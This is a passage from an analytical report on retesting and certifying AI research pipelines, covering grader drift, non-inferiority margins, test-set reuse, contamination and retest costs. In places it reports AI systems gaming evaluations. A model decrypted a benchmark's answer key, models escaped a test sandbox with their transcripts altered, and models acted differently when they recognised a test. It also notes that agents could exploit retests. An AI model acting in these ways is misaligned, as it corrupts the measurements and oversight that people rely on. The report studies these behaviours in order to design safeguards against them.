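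Asking the same grader again doesn't solve this. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated grades made them steadier but not more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that several verdicts from one grader add little when its errors are correlated.

The certifier of the invented pipeline can separate a change in the grader from a change in the pipeline by keeping the old pipeline's reports and regrading them. Suppose the old grader marked 160 of the 200 stored reports correct, and the new grader marks 152 of them correct. The new pipeline then gets 151 from the new grader. That is 9 tasks below the stored score of 160, almost the whole 5-point margin, but only one below the regraded score of 152. People should also read the reports on which the graders disagree to find out which grader is right.

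The human-scored anchors should include reports from both versions of the pipeline. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that graders trained on stronger models' answers were less accurate on weaker models' answers than on stronger models' answers, although they judged the weaker answers about as well as graders trained on weaker models' answers did. A certifier who used only recent reports as anchors could overestimate how well the new grader marks old ones.

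### When the old version is gone

The best comparison is an overlap test, which runs the old and new versions on the same tasks in the same week, with the same tools and grader. This requires a period when both versions are available, and users of DeepSeek's V4 Flash did not have one.

At certification, the operator should therefore store the result of every task in every run, the full reports, and the responses from outside tools, because nobody may be able to run the old version later. Storing only a total of 160 correct tasks is not enough, because a comparison on the same tasks requires knowing which 160 were correct. The operator should also run the old version more times than the first certificate requires. If all the variation is chance, comparing three runs of the new version with ten stored runs instead of three reduces the standard error of the difference by about a fifth.

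Retesting against stored scores has two weaknesses that the European Medicines Agency's draft describes for drug trials. When researchers compare a new drug with an established one without a placebo group, they have to assume that the established drug still works as well as it did in earlier trials. Stored scores require a similar assumption, but the search index may have grown or the grader may have changed. A careless trial also makes the two drugs look more alike than they are, which makes a false pass more likely. In a retest, tasks that are too easy have the same effect because they make any two versions look equal.

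Where it is ethical, the agency prefers to add a placebo group. A pipeline certifier faces no ethical obstacle to doing the equivalent. It could build a deliberately weaker pipeline around a small open model whose weights it stores, and run it at certification and at every retest. If the weak pipeline got 60% at certification and gets about 60% now, the tasks, tools and grader are probably working as before, and the stored scores are still a fair baseline. If it now gets 70%, something outside the model has made the test easier, and the new version's score is too high. If it does as well as the full pipeline, the tasks can't reveal a decline.

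## Whether a series of approved changes can add up to a decline

A non-inferiority test allows a small loss by design, so a pipeline can pass every retest and still get steadily worse. Suppose the certifier approves any version at most 2 points worse than the one before it. Twelve approvals could then take the invented pipeline from 80% to 56%.

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. One trial shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and a later trial shows that drug C is not much worse than drug B, but nobody has compared C with A or with a placebo. *A victim of its own progress* describes the risk in migraine prevention, where several similar drugs compete. It recommends basing the margin, which is how much worse a new drug may be, on the trials that first compared the established drug with a placebo. Narrower margins would also help, but they require bigger trials, and *Choice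 of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* notes that researchers may set wide margins to save time and money.

Mistaken approvals add to the loss. A sound test still has a 5% chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin. If the operator proposes twelve such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 46%.

The sample plan for the invented pipeline has this weakness for reworded prompts. A new main model has to reach a fixed total, but a reworded prompt only has to score close to the prompt it replaces. Even with the tighter limit of about 3 tasks per group, four rewordings could lower the no-difference group's score from 38 out of 50 to 26.

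### Simulated approval rules

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) tests several approval rules by simulation. It was written after the FDA proposed predetermined change control plans. In the simulations, a program makes a yes-or-no diagnosis and its maker keeps proposing new versions. A new version is acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity are each no more than 5 points below those of a reference version, and at least one of them is higher. The rules differ mainly in which version is the reference.

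In one simulation, the proposals got gradually worse over 200 rounds. Each lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the maker alternated which measure lost points. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the average sensitivity at the end of each simulation. Specificity was almost the same.

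| Approval rule | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the simulation of gradual decline, comparing each proposal with the latest version let through about nine changes and lost 7 points. Comparing with the first version prevented nearly all of that loss. But in the other simulation the first version was weak, so almost any proposal could match it. There, comparing with the first version let through about 42 changes and lost some of the earlier gains.

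A research pipeline faces both situations. Edits that save money often reduce quality a little, as when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort. New models usually improve quality, but later edits could gradually undo those gains.

### Which version to compare with

The corrected retest for the invented pipeline has 200 tasks, three runs of each version and a 5-point margin. If 10% of outcomes change between runs by chance, a version that is truly 2 points worse than the reference passes about 75% of the time. Suppose the operator proposes twelve versions in a row, each 2 points worse than the one in use. If the reference is always the latest approved version, about nine pass, and the pipeline falls about 18 points, to near 62%.

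If each proposal is compared with the original version, the first still has a 75% chance of approval. The next, 4 points below the original, has only a 19% chance, and one 6 points below has less than a 1% chance. The pipeline most likely ends up at 76%, so a fixed baseline limits the total loss to about the margin.

Comparing each new version only with the original doesn't protect improvements. If a new model raises the pipeline from 160 tasks to 180, a later edit that brings it down to 156 still passes against the original. Comparing with the latest version as well, as FDA asks, would stop that sudden drop but not a gradual decline from 180 to 156. The certifier should also compare each new version with the best one so far.

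The best score is partly luck, however. Among ten equally good versions, the highest score would typically be about 3 tasks above the true average. The operator should therefore rerun the best version before it becomes a reference. Under one of Feng and colleagues' rules, a version becomes a "benchmark" only if a statistical test shows it is better than the previous benchmark.

### What an error budget costs

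An error budget limits the total chance of a mistaken approval over a series of tests, and each test uses part of it. The simplest way to divide a 5% budget among twelve retests is to allow each a 0.42% chance of mistaken approval. The invented pipeline would then need to average about 157 tasks to pass instead of a little over 154, and an equally good version would fail about 11% of the time instead of just over 1%. In the design with one run of each version, the certifier would need about 480 tasks instead of 250 to keep an equally good version's chance of passing at 80%.

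A fixed budget also runs out eventually. Feng and colleagues avoided this by limiting the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within any 15 rounds, so the share of the budget used by a test becomes available again once the test falls outside that window. Another of their rules also adds to the budget whenever a new version becomes a benchmark.

In a simulation where every proposal was a large improvement, the stricter tests delayed some good versions. Sensitivity over the run averaged about 75.5% under the two error budgets, 77.1% when the reference was the latest version, and 79.0% when the maker released everything. That is a modest loss of sensitivity in exchange for protection against gradual decline, though it would be larger for a pipeline whose models improve quickly.

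An error budget's guarantee also holds only if the data keep coming from the same distribution, according to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020). Feng and colleagues simulated conditions that kept changing which version was better. The program with an error budget finished at 63%, while the unchanged first version finished at 77%. A research pipeline could have the same problem if its questions move into a new field while the test tasks stay the same.

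### How a test set wears out

A certifier who reuses the same 200 tasks has a further problem, because the results of each retest influence the next version. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the general danger with a cartoon in which scientists test many colours of jelly bean for a link with acne until one shows a link by chance.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how easily this happens. It describes a simulation with 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no method could predict the labels better than 50% of the time. Half the records were for training, and the other half were a holdout set, kept aside for testing. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that also did so in the holdout set, and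 combined the best 500 into a predictor. Although the analyst had used the holdout set only to check each attribute, which looks like good practice, the predictor scored over 63% on the holdout set but 50% on new data.

Their solution, Thresholdout, controls how much each check reveals. For a pipeline, it would work like this:

1. The operator has practice tasks, and the certifier has a sealed set of the same kind.
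2. The operator submits a new version with its score on the practice tasks.
3. If the score on the sealed set is within a few points of the practice score, the certifier confirms the practice score and reveals nothing else. The exact cut-off varies randomly.
4. If the two scores are further apart, the certifier returns the sealed score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
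5. When the budget reaches zero, the certifier stops using the sealed set.

With a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout kept the analyst from being misled in the same experiment, which had a holdout set of 10,000 records. For the formal guarantee to cover twelve retests to within 5 points at 95% confidence, a certifier would need about 4 million tasks, even with a budget of one. A certifier with 200 tasks can still use the idea, but the guarantee won't apply.

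*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) develops methods for smaller test sets. The certifier tells the developer only whether it approved each change. But each answer can change what the developer tries next, so over twelve decisions the developer could submit any of 4,095 different candidates. Dividing the 5% error budget equally among all of them would raise the invented pipeline's retest from 250 tasks to about 1,020. Feng and colleagues reduce this number by passing an approved change's share of the budget on to later tests, and by taking into account that successive versions tend to be similar.

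In one simulation, a developer deliberately tried to exploit a test set of 100 cases over 50 changes, starting from a model that nobody could improve. When each change faced an ordinary significance test at the 10% level, at least one inferior version was approved in 75% of runs. The estimated improvement was at least 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the model had actually got 0.025 worse on average. The corrected methods kept the chance of any bad approval at about 10%. In a second simulation, where a well-meaning developer made mostly good changes, the simplest correction approved 2 on average and the best method approved 5.5.

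The developer in the first simulation saw only approvals and rejections, so keeping the tasks secret and returning a single verdict is not enough without a stricter pass mark. Few human operators would try this hard to exploit a test, but an AI agent that edits its own pipeline to pass retests could do so without anyone intending it, much as Chen and colleagues' agents resubmitted unchanged models.

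### When the tasks get into training data

A test set can also become less reliable without the operator doing anything, because a new model may have seen the tasks in training. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some of the tasks. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 described the exact code change behind one fix. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, partly because their tests required details missing from the task descriptions. OpenAI did not estimate how many points this exposure added to scores.

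Contamination matters more when the model changes than when the same model runs in two scaffolds, as in much of Liu and Han's work, because the same model has seen the same tasks in both. Suppose 20 of the 200 certification tasks have leaked. The old model got 16 of them right, and the new one gets all 20. On the other 180, the score falls from 144 to 140. The total is 160 both times, so the leak hides the decline on the other tasks.

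Keeping the tasks secret solves only part of the problem. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five ways a model can get help with a test:

- Direct: the task itself is in the training data.
- Derivative: the training data include the source from which somebody wrote the task, such as a published paper.
- Temporal: somebody settled the question before the model's training ended, so the model can remember the answer instead of working it out.
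- Distributional: the task is new, but it follows a familiar pattern.
- Acquired: the model finds the answer during the test.

A private test set prevents only direct contamination, and it may not do that for long. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted test sets can get into training data indirectly, for example when one model learns from another's outputs. An operator who rents a model also sends the test tasks to the provider's servers at every retest, so the certifier needs a contract that forbids the provider from training on them.

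The acquired kind can undermine even new tasks. While Claude Opus 4.6 was searching the web, a question's odd structure led it to look for the benchmark the question came from. It identified the benchmark, BrowseComp, and found the encrypted answers and the key online. According to The Decoder, it then wrote a program to decrypt all 1,266 answers. Anthropic flagged 11 unintended solutions, blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got 8 right, and its best score on the benchmark fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

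Reading the transcripts can reveal this kind of cheating, but a capable model might interfere with them. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment, and investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. The developer had deliberately relaxed the safeguards, so this case is weak evidence of how often such incidents would happen in a research pipeline.

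### When newer models recognise the test

Models also differ in how well they recognise tests, which can distort a comparison between old and new versions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked after a task, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of tasks, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A certifier who only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

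Recognising a test can change what a model does, but doesn't always. *Value Leakage* (2026) offers some of the clearest evidence of a change. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models, though most tests give much weaker clues than an explicit note. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But the suspicion did not systematically change outcomes. In one run, a model decided it was in a simulated test, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a chemical, and poured it.

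Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs when it thinks the work is real and 2% when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 12.5% of tests, it cheats in 9.0% of test runs. A new model recognises 45.5% of tests and cheats in 13% of runs that it thinks are real. If it still cheats in 2% of runs that it thinks are tests, its rate in test runs is only 8.0%. The retest shows a slight improvement, although cheating in real work has risen by nearly a third. The real effect is probably smaller, because this example assumes that the models always act on what they recognise, but comparing with an older baseline would not reveal the increase.

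### Remedies and their weaknesses

Writing fresh tasks helps against both overuse and leaks. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks but admits they take a lot of resources. New tasks may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so the operator has to run the old version on them too, which is impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model that version used. Replacing a quarter of the tasks at a time is a good compromise, because the other 150 still link the new scores to the old ones. To check whether the model relies on familiar patterns, the certifier can change names, numbers and irrelevant details in some tasks and see whether the score drops.

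The certifier should also keep a sealed reserve of tasks that it never uses for routine retests. It would run the reserve at certification, store the results, and run it again at long intervals. If the routine score holds at 80% while the reserve score falls to 72%, the routine tasks have probably stopped detecting declines. But each run reveals a little about the reserve tasks, and 200 tasks are too few to detect a small decline reliably.

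Limits on reusing test tasks are easy to apply. The certifier can report only its verdict and retire a task set after a fixed number of retests, counting failed ones. But an operator whose change fails then gets no clue about what went wrong, so it needs separate practice tasks to investigate.

Occasional full revalidation catches what the smaller tests miss. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts could analyse a device thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. A research pipeline may change its main model several times in that period, so the certifier should also require a full revalidation after a set number of approvals, such as twelve. Each revalidation should compare the current version directly with the certified one and with the best one since, on tasks from the reserve. Revalidation finds a decline only after it has happened, and the operator then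 has to recheck the findings released in the meantime.

None of these remedies stops a model from behaving better in tests than in real work. Unmarked test tasks in the live queue help if the model can't tell them apart from real ones. After each change of model, the certifier can also have people check a random sample of the pipeline's real transcripts for cheating and compare the rate with the one in the retest. If cheating is much more common in the real work, the certifier shouldn't rely on the retest score.

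## What retesting costs against the pace of change

An operator pays for this testing again whenever the pipeline changes. If a retest takes longer than the gap between model releases, an operator who always runs the newest model will never have a certified pipeline.

### The price of one retest

The sample plan tests a new main model on 250 tasks, the usual 200 plus 50 new ones. The old and new versions each do every task three times, for a total of 1,500 runs. Reusing the old version's stored results on the usual 200 tasks would cut this to 900. A reworded prompt needs 600 runs. There is no certified research pipeline to take prices from, but several 2026 benchmarks report what similar work costs.

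*Video2World* (2026) has 222 tasks in which coding agents build interactive models of the scenes in videos. Running nine agents through all of them cost about $9,700 and took 1,044 agent-hours, or $4.85 and half an hour per run. In *RLE-Bench* (2026), agents do the work of robot-learning engineers for about two and a half hours per run. Its 51 runs cost $3,899 with GPT-6 Astra, $2,247 with Claude Fable 5.1 and $39 with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

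Open-ended research costs much more. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models AI research problems with up to 40 hours on a graphics processor. Runs with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the processor.

| Price taken from | Length of a run | Cost per run | New model (1,500 runs) | Reworded prompt (600 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Video2World*, average of nine agents | Half an hour | $4.85 | $7,300 | $2,900 |
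| *RLE-Bench*, Fable 5.1 | 2.5 hours | $44 | $66,000 | $26,000 |
| *TasteVal*, Opus 5.5 | Up to 40 processor-hours | $282 | $423,000 | $169,000 |

Most of the invented pipeline's questions, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer, probably belong in the first two rows, because the pipeline mainly queries a model and analyses the replies. Tasks that involve training can cost more than any row in the table. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) allows eight processors for up to 24 hours per run, which costs up to $480 at $2.50 per processor-hour, before model fees.

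Staff time adds to the cost. Jaffe and Sherburn valued their experts' time at $119 an hour. At that rate, spending 20 minutes reading each of 150 transcripts, a tenth of the total, would cost about $6,000, nearly as much as the cheapest set of runs. Writing new tasks could cost far more. They estimate that each of their tasks took 30 hours to design and build, so 50 new ones would cost about $180,000. Certification tasks can be simpler, but even at five hours each, 50 would cost about $30,000.

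### How often something changes

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, an average of one every 12 days. Artificial Analysis described the last, Gemini 4 Neon, as a continued acceleration. Releases had been slower and less predictable earlier in the year. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro, promised for June, had still not appeared by early September.

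The pace is faster across the industry. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* ("A new flagship every six days on average..."), a 2026 news article by 新智元, counts 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI between January and 22 September, or one every 19 days. Ten Chinese companies released at least 28 more. The average gap between Anthropic's releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second.

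*Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports a six-week half-life for models in use, based on data from the hosting company Vercel.

A pipeline built only on Claude would have faced about one release a month in late 2026, and one that mixes companies' models, as The AI Scientist does, would face more. Scaffolds change too. Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line agents, listed 50 agents at its launch in October 2025. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) counted 51 more over the next three and a half months, with 17 types of scaffold not found in the first batch. Few operators would replace their scaffold that often, but the one they already use also changes. Anthropic's three harmful changes to Claude Code came within 43 days, along with many other changes.

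### The certified share of time

Suppose a pipeline must always use the newest version, a release comes every *D* days, and a retest takes *T* days. After each release, the pipeline is uncertified until the retest ends, so

$$\text{certified share of time}=1-\frac{T}{D}\qquad (T<D)$$

With Google's 12-day gap and a seven-day retest, the share is 1 − 7/12, or 42%. Seven days is quick, and might allow two days for the runs and five for people to read transcripts, look into the tasks whose results changed and approve the new version.

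If a scaffolding update that also needs seven days of testing arrives midway between model releases, *D* drops to 6 and the pipeline is never certified.

The formula assumes evenly spaced releases, but real ones bunch together. In April 2026, four Chinese companies released flagship models within five days. The pipeline is certified whenever no release has come in the past seven days. If releases come at random times, 12 days apart on average, that is true *e*<sup>−7/12</sup>, or 56%, of the time. This is more than with even spacing, because bunched releases leave longer gaps between them.

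An operator can also skip releases. Switching at every second release keeps the pipeline certified for 1 − 7/24, or 71%, of the time, and switching at every eighth keeps it certified for 93%. While the provider still serves the old version, the operator can stay on it until the new one passes. The pipeline then stays certified throughout, but it runs on an older model.

### What standing still costs

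*TasteVal* gives the best available estimate of the cost of retesting. The tested model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed agent running on Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code, so the tested model's coding skill hardly affects the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, and used the best expert attempt at each task as the baseline. If a model reaches the expert's score with half the processor time, its "compute multiplier" is 2.

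Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and doubled every 14 months before that. If the trend continues, a pipeline whose model is three months old gets half as much from its experiments as one with the newest model.

The table shows this for an operator who adopts a new model at fixed intervals. The last column gives the pipeline's average efficiency relative to the newest model, assuming the operator keeps using the old version during each seven-day retest.

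| New model every | Retests a year | Certified share if the operator switches at once | Average efficiency if the operator waits for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 30 | 42% | 91% |
| 24 days | 15 | 71% | 87% |
| 96 days | 4 | 93% | 67% |
| 365 days | 1 | 98% | 32% |

Moving from the 96-day schedule to the 12-day one gives about 35% more research for the same spending on experiments, but requires about 27 more retests a year. At $7,300 each, the extra retests pay for themselves if the operator spends more than about $560,000 a year on experiments. At $66,000 each, the threshold is about $5 million a year. The consultancy IntuitionLabs' *Changing AI Models in Validated Workflows* (2026) calls full revalidation at every update "unaffordable" at the current pace, which is probably true for a small laboratory but not for a large AI company.

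The 67% average efficiency on the 96-day schedule is uncertain. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which would give an average between 51% and 78%. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of each model's final result, regardless of how much of the budget it used. That measure doubled every 14.6 months, which would give the same schedule an average efficiency of 92%. Delay therefore matters more to an operator short of processors than to one who can run experiments for longer.

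*TasteVal* uses tasks that need only one processor and have a clear score that usually takes under ten minutes to compute. It doesn't measure whether a model picks problems worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by half or more, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. Progress may slow if further gains depend on new ideas.

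The most important gap for a certificate is between efficiency and correctness. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured the variation between runs at the start and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. *TasteVal* scores the final product on held-out data, so mistaking a chance improvement for a real one during development lowers a model's score only a little. A research pipeline that made the same mistake would publish a false finding. The operator loses some efficiency while waiting for a retest, but the newer model's higher efficiency is no evidence that its conclusions are more reliable.

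### Running fewer tasks

A focused retest depends on knowing which tasks a change is likely to affect. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, describe a method for finding them:

1. The operator runs all the tasks on the old version and keeps the full logs.
2. A search program sorts the tasks into small groups in which the agent behaved similarly and mostly succeeded or mostly failed.
3. After a change, the operator runs one to four tasks from each group.
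4. The method compares the new logs and results with the old ones and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse.

They tested it on software bugs with two model changes and two prompt changes. It beat a random order by 8% to 49% on a measure of how early the worsened groups appear in the ranking. It usually did better when the operator ran more tasks per group. But with four tasks from each of 52 groups, the operator runs 208 of the 500 tasks, over 40%, before seeing that ranking.

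The prompt changes show why checking results by group as well as overall is useful. One edit renamed the command for submitting work and reworded the instructions around it. The success rate fell from 56.4% to 50.6%, and 28 of the 52 groups got worse. Another edit raised the rate from 37.8% to 62.4%, but 12 of 60 groups got worse. Muse and colleagues counted a group as worse if its failure rate rose at all, so chance probably explains some of these increases.

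A certifier should use such a ranking to decide which tasks to run first, because a bad version will then fail sooner. It shouldn't base a pass on the top-ranked groups alone, because those tasks are a biased sample and the ranking could miss the group that matters. The method also relies on signals specific to software, such as whether the agent edited the same files as the known fix, so a research pipeline would need equivalents.

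Ndzomga's simpler method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, since tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails reveal little about which agent is better. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and still ranked the agents nearly correctly, but predictions of their actual scores became much worse when the scaffold changed. The certifier needs accurate scores to tell whether the new version is within 5 points of the old one. The method also drops easy tasks that a new model might start to fail. It is therefore better suited to choosing between candidate models before the retest.

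Retesting becomes harder to make cheaper as the tests come closer to real research. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), researchers have made simple question-and-answer benchmarks 100 to 200 times cheaper while preserving the ranking of models. The best methods for agent benchmarks make them only 2 to 3.5 times cheaper, and there is no general method for reducing the cost of benchmarks in which the agent trains a model.

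Giving each run a smaller budget is also risky. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the compute limit changes both an agent's measured ability and how fast the best models seem to improve. *TasteVal* suggests why. In its tests, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved their solution after the first 30 of the 40 processor-hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. A retest that stopped at 30 hours would understate the newer model's lead.

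### Stopping early

The certifier can save runs without changing the test by stopping once the result is certain. Under the corrected rule for the invented pipeline, a new model needs at least 463 correct out of 600, an average of a little over 154 of 200 across three rounds. It can no longer pass once it makes 138 errors. A version that gets 65% right will reach that point after about 394 runs, which saves a third of the work. A version that gets 80% right needs about 579 runs to be sure of passing, so stopping early saves almost nothing on good versions.

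To reduce the testing that good versions need, the certifier needs a sequential test, which allows a pass at planned checkpoints. Each extra look at the results gives a version another chance to pass by luck. With three looks and the ordinary pass mark at each, the chance of approving a version that is worse by the full margin rises from 5% to about 10%. Using a stricter 2.3% level at each look brings the overall chance back to 5%.

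Suppose 10% of outcomes change between runs by chance, and the new model is as good as the old one. It would then pass after one run of the 200 tasks about 60% of the time, and would need 1.5 runs on average instead of 3. This roughly halves the testing needed for good versions, which are the ones an operator most wants to approve quickly.

But stopping early leaves less evidence about rare errors. After 200 clean runs, the upper limit on the rate of invented data is 1.5%, compared with 0.5% after 600.

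The operator can also cut individual runs short. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on logs from earlier agents to predict whether a run will succeed, and stopped the run once a prediction was confident enough. Across three benchmarks this saved 13% to 26% of the agents' steps, and the predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time. Stopping early shifted each agent's score by one or two points on average. That is a large error when the whole margin is 5 points, and it could be larger for a new model that works differently from the agents in the training data. Stopping a run halfway would also miss an agent that invents results just before the deadline.

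### Sharing results and automating the grading

Many operators will retest the same model in the same week. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that laboratories, academics and auditors keep paying for the same evaluations, partly because most results are reported as a single number, without the scaffold, prompt and random seed. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format and a public store of results, which held about 230,000 model-benchmark pairs.

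Suppose ten operators use the same model and scaffolding with their own prompts. Ten full revalidations at $66,000 each would cost $660,000. If one organisation did the full revalidation and each operator then ran a focused retest at about $26,000, the total would be about $330,000. This works only if the model and scaffolding are identical across operators, because the same model can gain in one scaffold and lose in another, as Liu and Han found with V4.1-Flash. Sharing also gives more people access to the test tasks, and a weakness in the shared tests would let the same fault into all ten pipelines.

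Automated grading saves people's time, but a strong grader can be expensive. In PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents replicate machine-learning papers, an agent's work on one paper cost about $400 in model fees. Grading that work cost $66 with the small model o3-mini and would have cost about $830 with o1, about twice as much as the work itself. Checking the test tasks themselves is much cheaper. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) put the cost of a model's check at about $0.60 per task, so checking 50 new tasks before use would cost about $30.

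Jaffe and Sherburn's approach to detecting cheating is a good compromise. An agent running on Opus 5.5 read the full log of every run, and people then checked each submission it flagged. A certifier should also have people read some of the logs the agent didn't flag, to find out what it misses.

### Evidence that takes time

Some of the best evidence about a pipeline's findings comes from other researchers, who repeat the experiments or build on the results. They choose when to do this, so a certifier can't speed it up by buying more processors. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* ranked papers by how often others cited them in their first 15 months. At one release every 12 days, about 38 new versions would come out in those 15 months. Citations also measure attention more than truth, so a certifier would need replications as well.

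Expert opinion is quicker but less reliable. Anthropic's TASTE test contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, each labelled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with those labels 77% of the time.

Evidence that arrives after a version has been replaced can still show whether certification works, though it can't certify the current version. If versions that scored 80% on known-answer tasks produce findings that hold up only 60% of the time, the tasks are too easy or too unlike real research, and the certifier should change them for every later version. This check requires the operator to record which version produced each finding. Somebody also has to pay for replicating a random sample of the findings, because other researchers will mostly repeat the surprising ones.

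### Whether automation speeds up retesting too

AI already speeds up research. 新智元 cites Anthropic's figures that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Retesting should benefit at least as much, because known-answer tasks have clear results and don't depend on one another. With enough processors, an operator can run all 1,500 at once, whereas a researcher often needs one result before choosing the next experiment. The cost also falls. In *TasteVal*, a run with Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as a human expert's run. According to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year.

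According to the same talk, thorough evaluation of the newest models costs millions a year because those models perform better with more computing. Better pipelines also get longer tasks, and much of that time is spent waiting. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project that spent about 90% of its time on training or queueing for processors, so an infinitely fast agent would have saved only about one week. A retest can't finish before its longest task does, even if all the tasks run in parallel.

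Human work also limits how fast a pipeline can be retested. If the seven-day retest has two days of runs and five days of human work, making the runs ten times faster shortens it only to 5.2 days. With a release every 12 days, the share of time the pipeline is certified rises from 42% to 57%. If automation also halves the gap between releases, to six days, that share drops to 13%. Automating the human work would help far more, but then a model would decide whether another model's research is sound, and the certifier would need evidence that the judging model is good enough.
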